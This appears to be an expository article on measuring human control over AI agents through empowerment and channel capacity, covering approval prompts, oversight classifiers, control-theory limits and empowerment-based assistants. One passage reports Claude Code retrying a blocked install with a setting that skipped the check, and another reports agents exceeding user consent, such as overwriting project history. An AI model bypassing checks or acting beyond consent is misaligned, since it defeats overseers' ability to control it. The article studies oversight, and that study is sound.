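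Agents more often propose a finished product. If the agent shows one complete version at a time and stops when the person accepts, the person ends up with either one of the versions shown or nothing. Ten proposals therefore have only eleven possible results, and the capacity is $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits. Offering all 1,024 versions this way would take 1,024 proposals.

A person who wants something specific does even worse. Suppose they want exactly one of the 1,024 versions, each equally likely, and reject all the others. The chance that it appears among the ten proposals is about 1%, and the result provides on average only 0.11 bits of information about which version they wanted.

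| Ten proposals | Possible final results | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits the remaining versions in half | 1,024 | 10.00 |
| Ten different finished versions in turn | 11 | 3.46 |
| The same version ten times | 2 | 1.00 |
| The same version ten times, and the agent builds it whatever the answers | 1 | 0.00 |

Most real sequences lie between these cases. A designer might answer each rejection with a slightly lighter shade of blue. These proposals count as different only if the description of the final state records exact shades. If it records only the colour, ten such proposals have two possible results, a blue page or no page, so the capacity is 1 bit.

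To distinguish steering from clicking, the calculation must also leave out the conversation log and measure only the effect on the final product. Ten approve-or-reject clicks can produce 1,024 different logs, so if the log counts as part of the later state, the clicks have a capacity of 10 bits even if the agent ignores them all.

A rejection also loses its effect when the agent reaches the same result by another route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a check stopped Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from installing new software, and the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check. A program refused here, but the arithmetic is the same when a person refuses. If an agent gets around a refusal nine times out of ten, the accept-or-reject decision has a capacity of only 0.05 bits.

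Whether a series of approvals amounts to steering depends on who writes the proposals and what happens after a rejection. The number of times the person gets to answer only sets an upper limit on their control.

### Approval rates in practice

In its manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for permission before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The entropy of such a decision is

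$$H = -0.97\log_2 0.97 - 0.03\log_2 0.03 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action, so each answer carries at most 0.19 bits on average into the later state, about a fifth of the one bit that a reliable accept-or-reject decision could carry. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate, for which the limit is 0.37 bits.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. One decision about a plan can convey as much as five decisions about individual commands. A developer who answers 100 permission prompts in a day conveys at most 19 bits. Two words picked freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry slightly more if the agent acted differently on each possible pair.

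These are upper limits, and the true figures could be far lower even for an excellent reviewer. If a user always accepts harmless commands and always rejects dangerous ones, the command determines the answer, so effective empowerment, which takes the current state as known, is zero at every prompt. Entropy also doesn't measure whether rejections prevent damage. It is 0.19 bits both for a user who rejects 3% of commands at random and for one who rejects exactly the 3% that would do damage.

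Telling these users apart requires evidence about which commands people reject. Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but this doesn't explain why the rate was lower later in a session. The accept and reject buttons and their nominal capacity stayed the same throughout.

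To fix this, Anthropic removed most of the prompts. In "auto mode", a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands the testers had faced. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

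A user in auto mode can't approve or reject a command that runs without a prompt. The mode reduces their capacity over individual commands while protecting them better from dangerous ones, so more approval capacity doesn't by itself mean more safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

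Like the supervisor who never presses "stop", a person who never uses a working veto has 1 bit of capacity and 0 bits of effective empowerment. A log with no rejections could mean that the person agrees with every proposal, has stopped reading them, or fears the consequences of refusing. The agent may also have learned what the person would reject and stopped proposing it. In that case, the veto influences everything the agent does, although nobody uses it. Measuring this influence would require comparing the agent's proposals under different patterns of rejection, because the log contains only approvals.

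Users may also have turned off the veto. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. For those commands, the person's approval capacity is zero until they change the setting. A log that records only which commands ran would not show whether the user had read and accepted each one or had never been prompted.

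A person can test whether an unused veto works by deliberately rejecting some harmless proposals. If 30 test rejections in a row succeed, the failure rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, and the capacity is then at least 0.76 bits. Both figures assume that the agent responds to a test as it would to a real rejection. The test also shows only whether the mechanism works, not whether the person would notice a proposal that deserves rejection. Measuring that takes an experiment like Anthropic's, with dangerous commands mixed in among ordinary ones.

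### Stakes

The formula for empowerment has no term for importance, so a veto over a missile launch and a choice between two paint colours both have a capacity of 1 bit. A dial with 1,024 shades of paint has a capacity of 10 bits, ten times that of the veto.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example where this leads a robot to choose the wrong kind of help. A person has three steps to reach one of four possible goals. Under one policy, the robot blocks the way to every goal, but the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. Each step offers eight choices, so the person's empowerment is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits.

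Under the other policy, the switches do nothing and the person can reach any of the four goals at any of three times. That makes 12 ways to succeed, plus the possibility of never reaching a goal, so the person's empowerment is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would hand over the useless switches and block the goals. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment between the two policies arbitrarily large.

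A longer horizon captures some kinds of stakes, because a catastrophe can destroy later options. Suppose a person will later choose among 1,024 outcomes, which gives them 10 bits of empowerment, unless a failure first removes all their influence. If the failure has a 50% chance of happening, their empowerment over the whole period is 5 bits. A reliable veto over the failure restores it to about 10 bits, so the veto adds about 5 bits, compared with the 1 bit that a yes-or-no choice can carry by itself.

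The correction is also weak when a catastrophe is unlikely. With a 1% chance of failure, the person has 9.9 bits without the veto and about 10 bits with it. If an assistant could instead offer them an extra choice between two colours, they would have 2,048 possible outcomes and 99% of 11 bits, or 10.89 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore offer the colours and leave the 1% risk in place.

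Some harms don't reduce the person's options, such as injuries to strangers or a loss of privacy the person never notices. Whatever horizon is used to compute empowerment, these harms count no more than other differences between states.

A designer could give important outcomes more weight or leave trivial variables out of the state description. Either method requires judging what matters to the person. Empowerment was attractive because it seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

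### Keeping up with a fast-changing system

So far the bit counts have described how many outcomes a person can select, but not how many bits they need. An early answer to that second question came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller can counter many different disturbances only if it has many different responses.

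Suppose a machine can develop 64 equally likely faults, and under any one response, different faults lead to different results. An operator with only two responses can at best reduce the 64 possible results to 32, which lowers the uncertainty about the result from 6 bits to 5. Eight responses can lower it to 3 bits, and the operator needs at least 64 to bring the machine to the same good state every time.

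Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected this law to Shannon's theorem about correction channels. A correction channel is an extra line that carries corrections to a message garbled by noise, and Shannon showed that its capacity limits how much error it can remove. Similarly, when a person supervises a machine, the amount of information their decisions can carry limits how much error those decisions can remove.

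Two responses can be enough under the law. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an introductory article, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. It manages because a great many situations call for one or the other of these responses.

A veto works well under the same condition. A train's emergency brake is enough for a fire, a broken rail or a person on the track, because a stopped train is usually safe. An airline pilot has no equivalent, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and different faults need different responses. An accept-or-reject decision can therefore protect a person against many kinds of error if rejection always leads to an acceptable state, but not if inaction is harmful or the person needs a particular alternative.

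Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, adds time to this picture. Its data-rate theorem concerns systems in which deviations grow unless something corrects them. For the simplest case, *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) gives the condition as

$$R > \log_2 A$$

Here $A$ is the factor by which a deviation grows between corrections, and $R$ is the number of bits available for each correction.

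An example shows why the condition holds. Suppose a deviation lies somewhere in a range 16 centimetres wide and triples every minute. After one minute the range is 48 centimetres wide. If the person gives one yes-or-no answer each minute, that answer can at best establish which half contains the deviation, so the correction leaves a range of 24 centimetres. The range therefore grows by half every minute and is about 58 times as wide after ten minutes, however well the person chooses. Containing a deviation that triples every minute requires more than 1.58 bits per minute. If the deviation only doubles, 1 bit per minute is the borderline.

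A system with several independent ways of drifting off course needs enough bits for all of them together. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states the limit as a sum over the system's unstable eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which are the growth factors with a magnitude greater than 1:

$$R_{\min} = \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

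The theorem counts the bits that pass from the measurement of a system to its controls. If those bits pass through a person who can only accept or reject, each decision carries at most 1 bit. The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts gives 0.19 bits per decision, which could contain only deviations that grow by less than about 14% between prompts. If an agent works ten times as fast and its errors grow ten times as fast, the person needs to send ten times as many bits per minute to contain them.

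These figures illustrate the limit for a linear system with a known growth factor. An AI agent that writes software isn't such a system, so they don't predict when a person would lose control of a real one. Extending the limit to nonlinear systems is difficult even in theory, because holding the state at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere become different problems, whereas one formula covers all three in the linear case.

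Errors and delays make the requirements stricter. For a noisy link, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* states the condition in terms of "anytime capacity", which is more demanding than Shannon's capacity. Shannon's capacity allows a receiver to wait for a long message before decoding it, but a correction to a growing deviation becomes less useful with every step of delay, so ten bits in an evening review don't replace ten bits spread over the day.

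A person can still control a fast system with few bits if another device handles the fast part. Someone who sets a thermostat makes one decision, and it then switches the heating on and off many times without them. Claude Code's classifier plays a similar role, and users can add their own rules about what it must never allow. The person then uses their bits to choose the rules and goals, and their control depends on how reliably the device applies them.

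### Figures to report side by side

No single capacity can describe all this. The definitions suggest several figures for a person's control, although this selection is not an established standard. The capacity over the final outcome shows how far the person can steer, and the capacity over each important variable shows whether they can prevent a particular harm. Both need a stated horizon and state description and, for a fast-changing system, the number of bits per unit of time and the delay before a decision takes effect.

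Effective empowerment should be reported alongside these capacities because it measures how much influence the person's behaviour actually generates. A careful reviewer and an inattentive one can have the same effective empowerment, so the report should also include how often the person stops something they would want to stop.

Separate capacities are needed, for example, when an agent is redesigning an online shop and may delete the old customer records along the way.

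| What the person can decide | Design (bits) | Customer records (bits) | Both together (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to delete the records | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 16 designs to use | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Which of 16 designs to use, and whether to delete the records | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Which of 32 designs to use | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Whether to accept a new design that requires deleting the records | 1 | 1 | 1 |

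Two of these arrangements give the person 5 bits in total, but only one lets the person save the records. The column for both together is still necessary because of the last row. In that row, the person has 1 bit over the design and 1 bit over the records, but a single decision settles both, so they can't have the new design and keep the records.

A system can also treat an approval as covering more than the person intended. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

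## Training assistants to raise a person's empowerment

Anthropic's classifier had to estimate what users had consented to, and most methods for training AI assistants involve a broader estimate of what a person wants. In reward inference, a program makes this estimate from the person's behaviour or feedback and then acts on it. Several groups have instead designed assistants that try to increase the person's empowerment and let the person choose the goal.

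*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path so they can walk. To carry them, the robot has to know where they want to go. A clear path helps with any destination down the hall and lets the person change their mind on the way.

### Reward inference and its failures

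Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behaviour to a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person wants it. The program usually assumes that people choose good actions more often than bad ones but sometimes make mistakes. In state $s$, a person with goal $g$ then takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}$$

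Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is how well the action serves the goal, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better action. After each action, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results to add up to one.

In assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and an assistant work together for the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. An assistant that is unsure of the reward therefore has a reason to watch, ask or wait before it does anything drastic.

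Chatbot developers mostly use feedback instead of demonstrations. People compare two answers, A and B, and a reward model learns scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ that predict their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

All of these methods can fail when the list of candidate goals is wrong. Suppose a robot considers only the kitchen and the office, starts with even odds, and sees a person take five steps that are each twice as likely for someone going to the kitchen as for someone going to the office. The odds are now 32 to 1, so the robot gives the kitchen a probability of 97%. If the person is going to the balcony next to the kitchen, the same five steps still put the kitchen at 97%, because the balcony isn't on the robot's list. More steps like these would make the robot more confident in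 the wrong goal.

The estimate can also leave out something that matters to the person. Imagine a traveller who has always picked the cheapest flight, but only from flights that left at a reasonable hour. An assistant that concludes the traveller cares only about price will book a four in the morning departure to save five euros. The past choices fit equally well with a traveller who also cares about departure time, so more data of the same kind can't show which conclusion is right.

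Preferences also change, and they differ between people. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a reward model that can't tell the raters apart gives short answers a score 0.41 higher. A chatbot that maximises the score will give everyone short answers. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object more generally that assistance games assume that a true utility function exists and that the assistant can identify it.

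Empowerment removes the list of goals, but the designer still has to specify the person's possible actions, the state description and the horizon.

### Three capacities in place of three laws

Isaac Asimov's science fiction robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, it must obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Salge and Polani point out that nobody can program these laws directly, because words such as "harm" are ambiguous even to lawyers and robots perceive the world differently from people. They proposed three channel capacities that would produce roughly similar behaviour without any language.

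| Asimov's law | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: do no harm | Human's | Human's | The robot protects the person and stays out of their way |
| Second: obey | Human's | Robot's | The robot stays within the person's influence and reacts reliably |
| Third: survive | Robot's | Robot's | The robot avoids damage and keeps itself able to act |

In each case the robot chooses its behaviour to increase the capacity. The first capacity is the human's empowerment, the second is what Salge and Polani call "transfer empowerment", and the third is the robot's empowerment.

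Their simulations use a flat room with walls. In one, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The beam doesn't hurt the robot, which can block it with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would move there. The robot has this incentive only when the person is close enough to get past the beam within the horizon. The person's empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to them, because it blocks some of their movements.

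Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot from drifting away. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance, because the person can stop the robot there by stepping forward or let it run by stepping back. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Only one of them can have full control over where the robot goes, so the robot loses control as the person gains it.

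A robot can raise transfer empowerment further by always reacting to the same human action in the same way, so that the person can learn to direct it with gestures. This is a weaker requirement than obedience, because the capacity is the same whether the robot turns left or right when someone points left, as long as it always turns the same way.

Salge and Polani leave open how to combine the three quantities. Under a strict order of priority, only the first would matter in practice, because there is almost always some tiny difference in human empowerment to pursue. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth, and note that most people would accept the scratch. A weighted sum allows such tradeoffs but requires someone to choose the weights.

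They suggest that the problem might disappear over a long enough horizon. Working robots protect people and extend what people can do, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would preserve itself even if human empowerment were its only goal. This is a conjecture, and it depends on long horizons, where empowerment is hardest to compute and may no longer distinguish one state from another. With a short horizon, a robot may stop someone from falling into a pit but can't account for restrictions whose benefits come later, such as environmental laws.

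### Game companions

Computer game designers had already tried a version of this idea. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it to control a companion that accompanies the player through a dungeon full of enemies. At each turn the companion picks the action with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}}] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}] + 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}}]$$

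The averages cover the others' possible next moves, and the horizon is two actions. Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, so it measures the companion's ability to affect the player. Salge and Polani's version runs in the opposite direction.

The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, although nobody had programmed it to defend anyone. It followed the player through a narrow corridor, which it would have avoided if it had maximised only its own empowerment. When enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first if the player would only be wounded, and sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

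The original formula also led the companion to ignore attacks on a player with plenty of health. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until its health reaches zero, so an injury has no effect on empowerment unless the character could die within the horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making a character's actions fail more often as its health falls.

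The companion also sometimes fled from the player. It treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so standing in the line of fire lowered its expected empowerment. The remedy was a "trust" rule under which the companion's predictions leave out player actions likely to kill it.

These results come from watching the companion in a few small scenarios. Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights by experimentation, added the fixes as problems appeared, and warn that the same weights might not work in another game. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), predicts that the method will work in any game where progress brings more options, such as a strategy game where players accumulate resources. It also changes the sign of the player's term to create enemies that try to reduce the player's empowerment.

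### Helpers that preserve choice

To compute another agent's empowerment, a helper needs to know what actions that agent has and what each would do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They replaced empowerment with three simpler measures of the choice available to the agent being helped, which they call the leader:

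- *Discrete choice* counts the states the leader may reach within $n$ steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three measures depend on how the leader behaves. If each action has a deterministic result, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state, which is called effective empowerment. With noise, entropic choice is higher than effective empowerment because it also counts variation that the leader didn't cause. For example, if a random wind blows the leader around the grid, the leader has high entropic choice but little control over where it goes.

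Immediate choice has a different weakness, in that it is higher when the leader is undecided. A leader that takes the left fork nine times out of ten because its goal lies there has 0.47 bits of immediate choice, while one that tosses a coin has 1 bit.

In the first test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper with a long horizon and enough weight on the future stood on the switch without knowing about the apple. In the second test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end hallway. A helper with a long horizon kept out of the way. A helper with a short horizon and a high weight on the future blocked the hallway's entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few choices.

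The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, where two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because choice changes at every step, whereas the reward changes only when a pursuer catches the leader. In both games they computed choice directly from the leader's policy, so these tests don't show that the helper could learn from observation alone.

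### AvE and the spread of outcomes

AvE, short for Assistance via Empowerment, adds the person's empowerment to whatever else the assistant is supposed to do:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

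An assistant that learns while somebody is using it needs a new empowerment value many times a second, which is too fast for an exact calculation. Du and colleagues therefore replaced $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ with a proxy. They simulate several sequences of random actions from the current state and compute the variance of the endpoints. High variance is taken as a sign that the person has a lot of control. On a simulated pendulum, the proxy was highest in the upright position, as true empowerment is.

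Variance as a proxy for empowerment can rank people in the wrong order, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many distinguishable outcomes the person can select. Suppose one person can reach only the two ends of a line ten metres long, and another can reach every whole metre from 0 to 10. If all endpoints are equally likely, the first has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of empowerment, and the second has a variance of 10 and 3.46 bits. Variance also rises when random disturbances scatter the endpoints, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is weak and similar in every state.

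The first experiment compared maximising a person's empowerment with inferring their goal. On a grid, a simulated person tried to reach a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks around them. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One version of the assistant maximised the person's empowerment, which it estimated from 1,000 sampled paths. Another kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated these probabilities from the person's moves. Each version had 100 trials per starting position, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

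| Assistant | Trapped in a corner: success (steps) | Trapped in the centre: success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
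| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 steps for goal inference with a long list of candidates covers only the half of the trials that succeeded.

The assistant that inferred goals was faster than the one that maximised empowerment when its list of possible goals was short and included the person's actual goal. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so both remained stuck. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move the block because the block restricts the person. Du and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that infers goals when it can and maximises empowerment when it can't.

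This was a simple version of goal inference. An assistant that solved the full assistance game would consider that a block on a possible goal might trap the person and prevent it from learning more about what they want. The experiment shows that acting on an uncertain guess can be worse than keeping options open, but a more careful inference method might also have avoided the trap.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A "copilot" program shared the controls and could replace the player's input. It had data on the player's last 20 inputs but not on the location of the landing site. Du and colleagues compared an ordinary copilot, trained on the game's reward for landing in the right place, with one trained on that reward plus the variance proxy as a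 bonus.

They first tested both with simulated pilots, made by impairing a program that landed successfully 58.2% of the time. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | With ordinary copilot | With empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
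| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

After 25 rounds of practice, 20 people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. Du and colleagues varied the order and didn't tell the players how the copilots differed. On average, players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one with the empowerment bonus (p < 0.0001).

With the bonus, the copilot slowed and steadied the lander. Without it, the copilot sometimes took over and steered away from the landing site. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some players' comments suggested that they gained stability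 but lost some control over the side thrusters.

Both copilots earned a reward for landing in the right place, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward. The empowerment proxy measured how controllable the lander was, without separating the player's influence from the copilot's. With the simulated pilot that did nothing, the copilot made every successful landing on its own. Better landings are therefore not direct evidence that the players had more control over steering.

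AvE's results depended on the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation and settled on 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in stable flight can go in many more directions than one on the ground. The player could then never land, which was the goal of the game.

They gave a goal inside a tunnel as another example. In a tunnel one cell wide, a person can reach 11 cells within five steps and has 3.46 bits of empowerment, compared with 5.93 bits in the open. Someone who wants an object from the tunnel has to give up options to get it, so an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment has a reason to keep them out. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper similarly blocked the dead end that contained the apple.

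Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested AvE on their two grids with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only with a horizon of 3, and it failed the other test by blocking the dead end with horizons of 3 and 12. No horizon they tried passed both tests. They suspect the proxy caused these failures because it mixes the helper's own options with the leader's.

### ESR and the effect of each action

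Random simulations become less useful as the environment gets more complicated, because random actions rarely lead to anything a person would do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoided simulations by learning from what the person actually does. Their method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR, and it maximises effective empowerment:

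$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The policies of the human and the assistant are $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$, and $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$. The later state $s^+$ occurs a random number of steps after $t$, with nearer times more likely. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives less weight to the distant future. Because the objective adds up the person's influence over time, the assistant can accept a decrease in that influence now to increase it later.

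ESR learns three representations, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes the present state together with the actions of both the assistant and the human.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ describes the state and the assistant's action but leaves out the human's.
- $\psi(s^+)$ describes a later state.

Contrastive estimation trains them so that multiplying $\phi$ with $\psi$, number by number, and adding up the results gives a high score when that later state is likely to follow. The same holds for $\phi'$ and $\psi$. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores:

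$$r = \left(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\right)^{\top} \psi(s^+)$$

Apart from a constant, this estimates the logarithm of how much more likely the human's action made the later state. Suppose a cook puts an onion in a pot and this makes a finished soup four times as likely as it was before anyone knew what the cook would do. If the soup follows, the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the assistant was going to finish the soup whatever the cook did, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

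Training repeats three steps. First, the human and the assistant act together while the program records what happens. The program then updates the three representations on the stored experience. Finally, it adjusts the assistant's policy with reinforcement learning to increase the reward. Training requires a record of the human's actions, but not a model of their goals or a simulator to try out alternatives.

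The reward favours outcomes that depend on the person, and this showed when the assistant played the cooking game Overcooked. It waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the human's lead. The same reward could also favour an assistant that holds back work the person would gladly have left to it, because the assistant earns nothing for work it does regardless of what the person does.

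**Results on the grid.** Myers and colleagues used the grid task from AvE, in which the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. On the harder versions, with up to ten blocks, ESR earned clearly higher rewards, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

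In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate recorded human play stood in for the human, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
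| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. Its lead over reward inference looks largest in Cramped Room, where reward inference did much worse than the random assistant. In the other two kitchens, reward inference did about as well as random. The random assistant is therefore the more useful comparison, and ESR beat it by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. The results show that this kind of assistant can be useful without a model of the person's goal, but they show less about how it compares with reward inference that works well.

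AvE, which also aims to increase empowerment, scores 5.13 in Cramped Room, far below random. So a poor estimate of empowerment can make an assistant do worse than one that acts at random.

These experiments used programs in place of humans, and Myers and colleagues note that real people may behave differently. They also note that the assistant learns by trial and error, which is slow and could be annoying or risky with a real person. They add that the method assumes the person and the assistant see the same state, and that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone.

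ESR maximises effective empowerment, so its results also depend on the person's habits. Myers and colleagues see the focus on actual behaviour as an advantage, because the assistant helps people reach the states they seem to want instead of every possible state. They also prove that, under strong assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward people obtain.

### Work since 2025

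These experiments used small networks trained from scratch in simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea to language models by training coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained empowerment and goal-inference assistants and measured their effect on a bystander who shared the grid. They tested four kinds of assistant with different abilities, each on 100 randomly generated grids. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the empowerment version reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27 to 56% of grids, depending on its abilities, and the goal-inference version did so in 49 to 96%. The difference was statistically significant only for the two kinds of assistant that could move any block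 from a distance.

Heitzig and Potham still want assistants that don't guess at a person's current goals, but they object to maximising channel capacity because a number of bits has no clear meaning in terms of what people can achieve. They replace channel capacity with a measure based on how likely a person would be to attain each of many possible goals.

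## Coding assistants that stop where a decision is needed

In October 2025, Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues at Berkeley and Princeton applied empowerment to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part of a program and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next decision. The setting resembles GitHub Copilot, which suggests a continuation at the cursor. The programmer can press a key to accept it, or ignore it and type something else.

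### Accepting and typing

In the model behind Empower, the state of the world is the text written so far. The assistant proposes a continuation, and the person accepts or rejects it and then writes the next token. Tokens are the short words, pieces of longer words, and symbols that language models take as input and produce as output.

This combines approval control and steering control in a single action. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion carries at most 1 bit, and choosing the next token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so the whole action carries up to about 18 bits. A person who rejects a suggestion can also type what they want instead of waiting for a better one.

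But those 17 bits are available at every point in the program. A person can type any token in the middle of an import statement as easily as when choosing an algorithm, and each token produces a different text. Channel capacity therefore can't be used to decide where an assistant should stop. Empower instead uses the objective from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually type. Most people finish an import statement the same way, so their typing there conveys almost no information.

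### Where the suggestion ends

Training requires only finished programs. Empower cuts each program at a random point and treats the text before the cut as the state $x$ and the tokens after it, $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, as what the person wrote next. A language model $\hat{\pi}$ estimates how likely that continuation was. The rule then keeps the longest stretch whose negative log-likelihood, or surprisal, stays below a threshold $\eta$:

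$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(y_1, \ldots, y_i \mid x) < \eta \,\}$$

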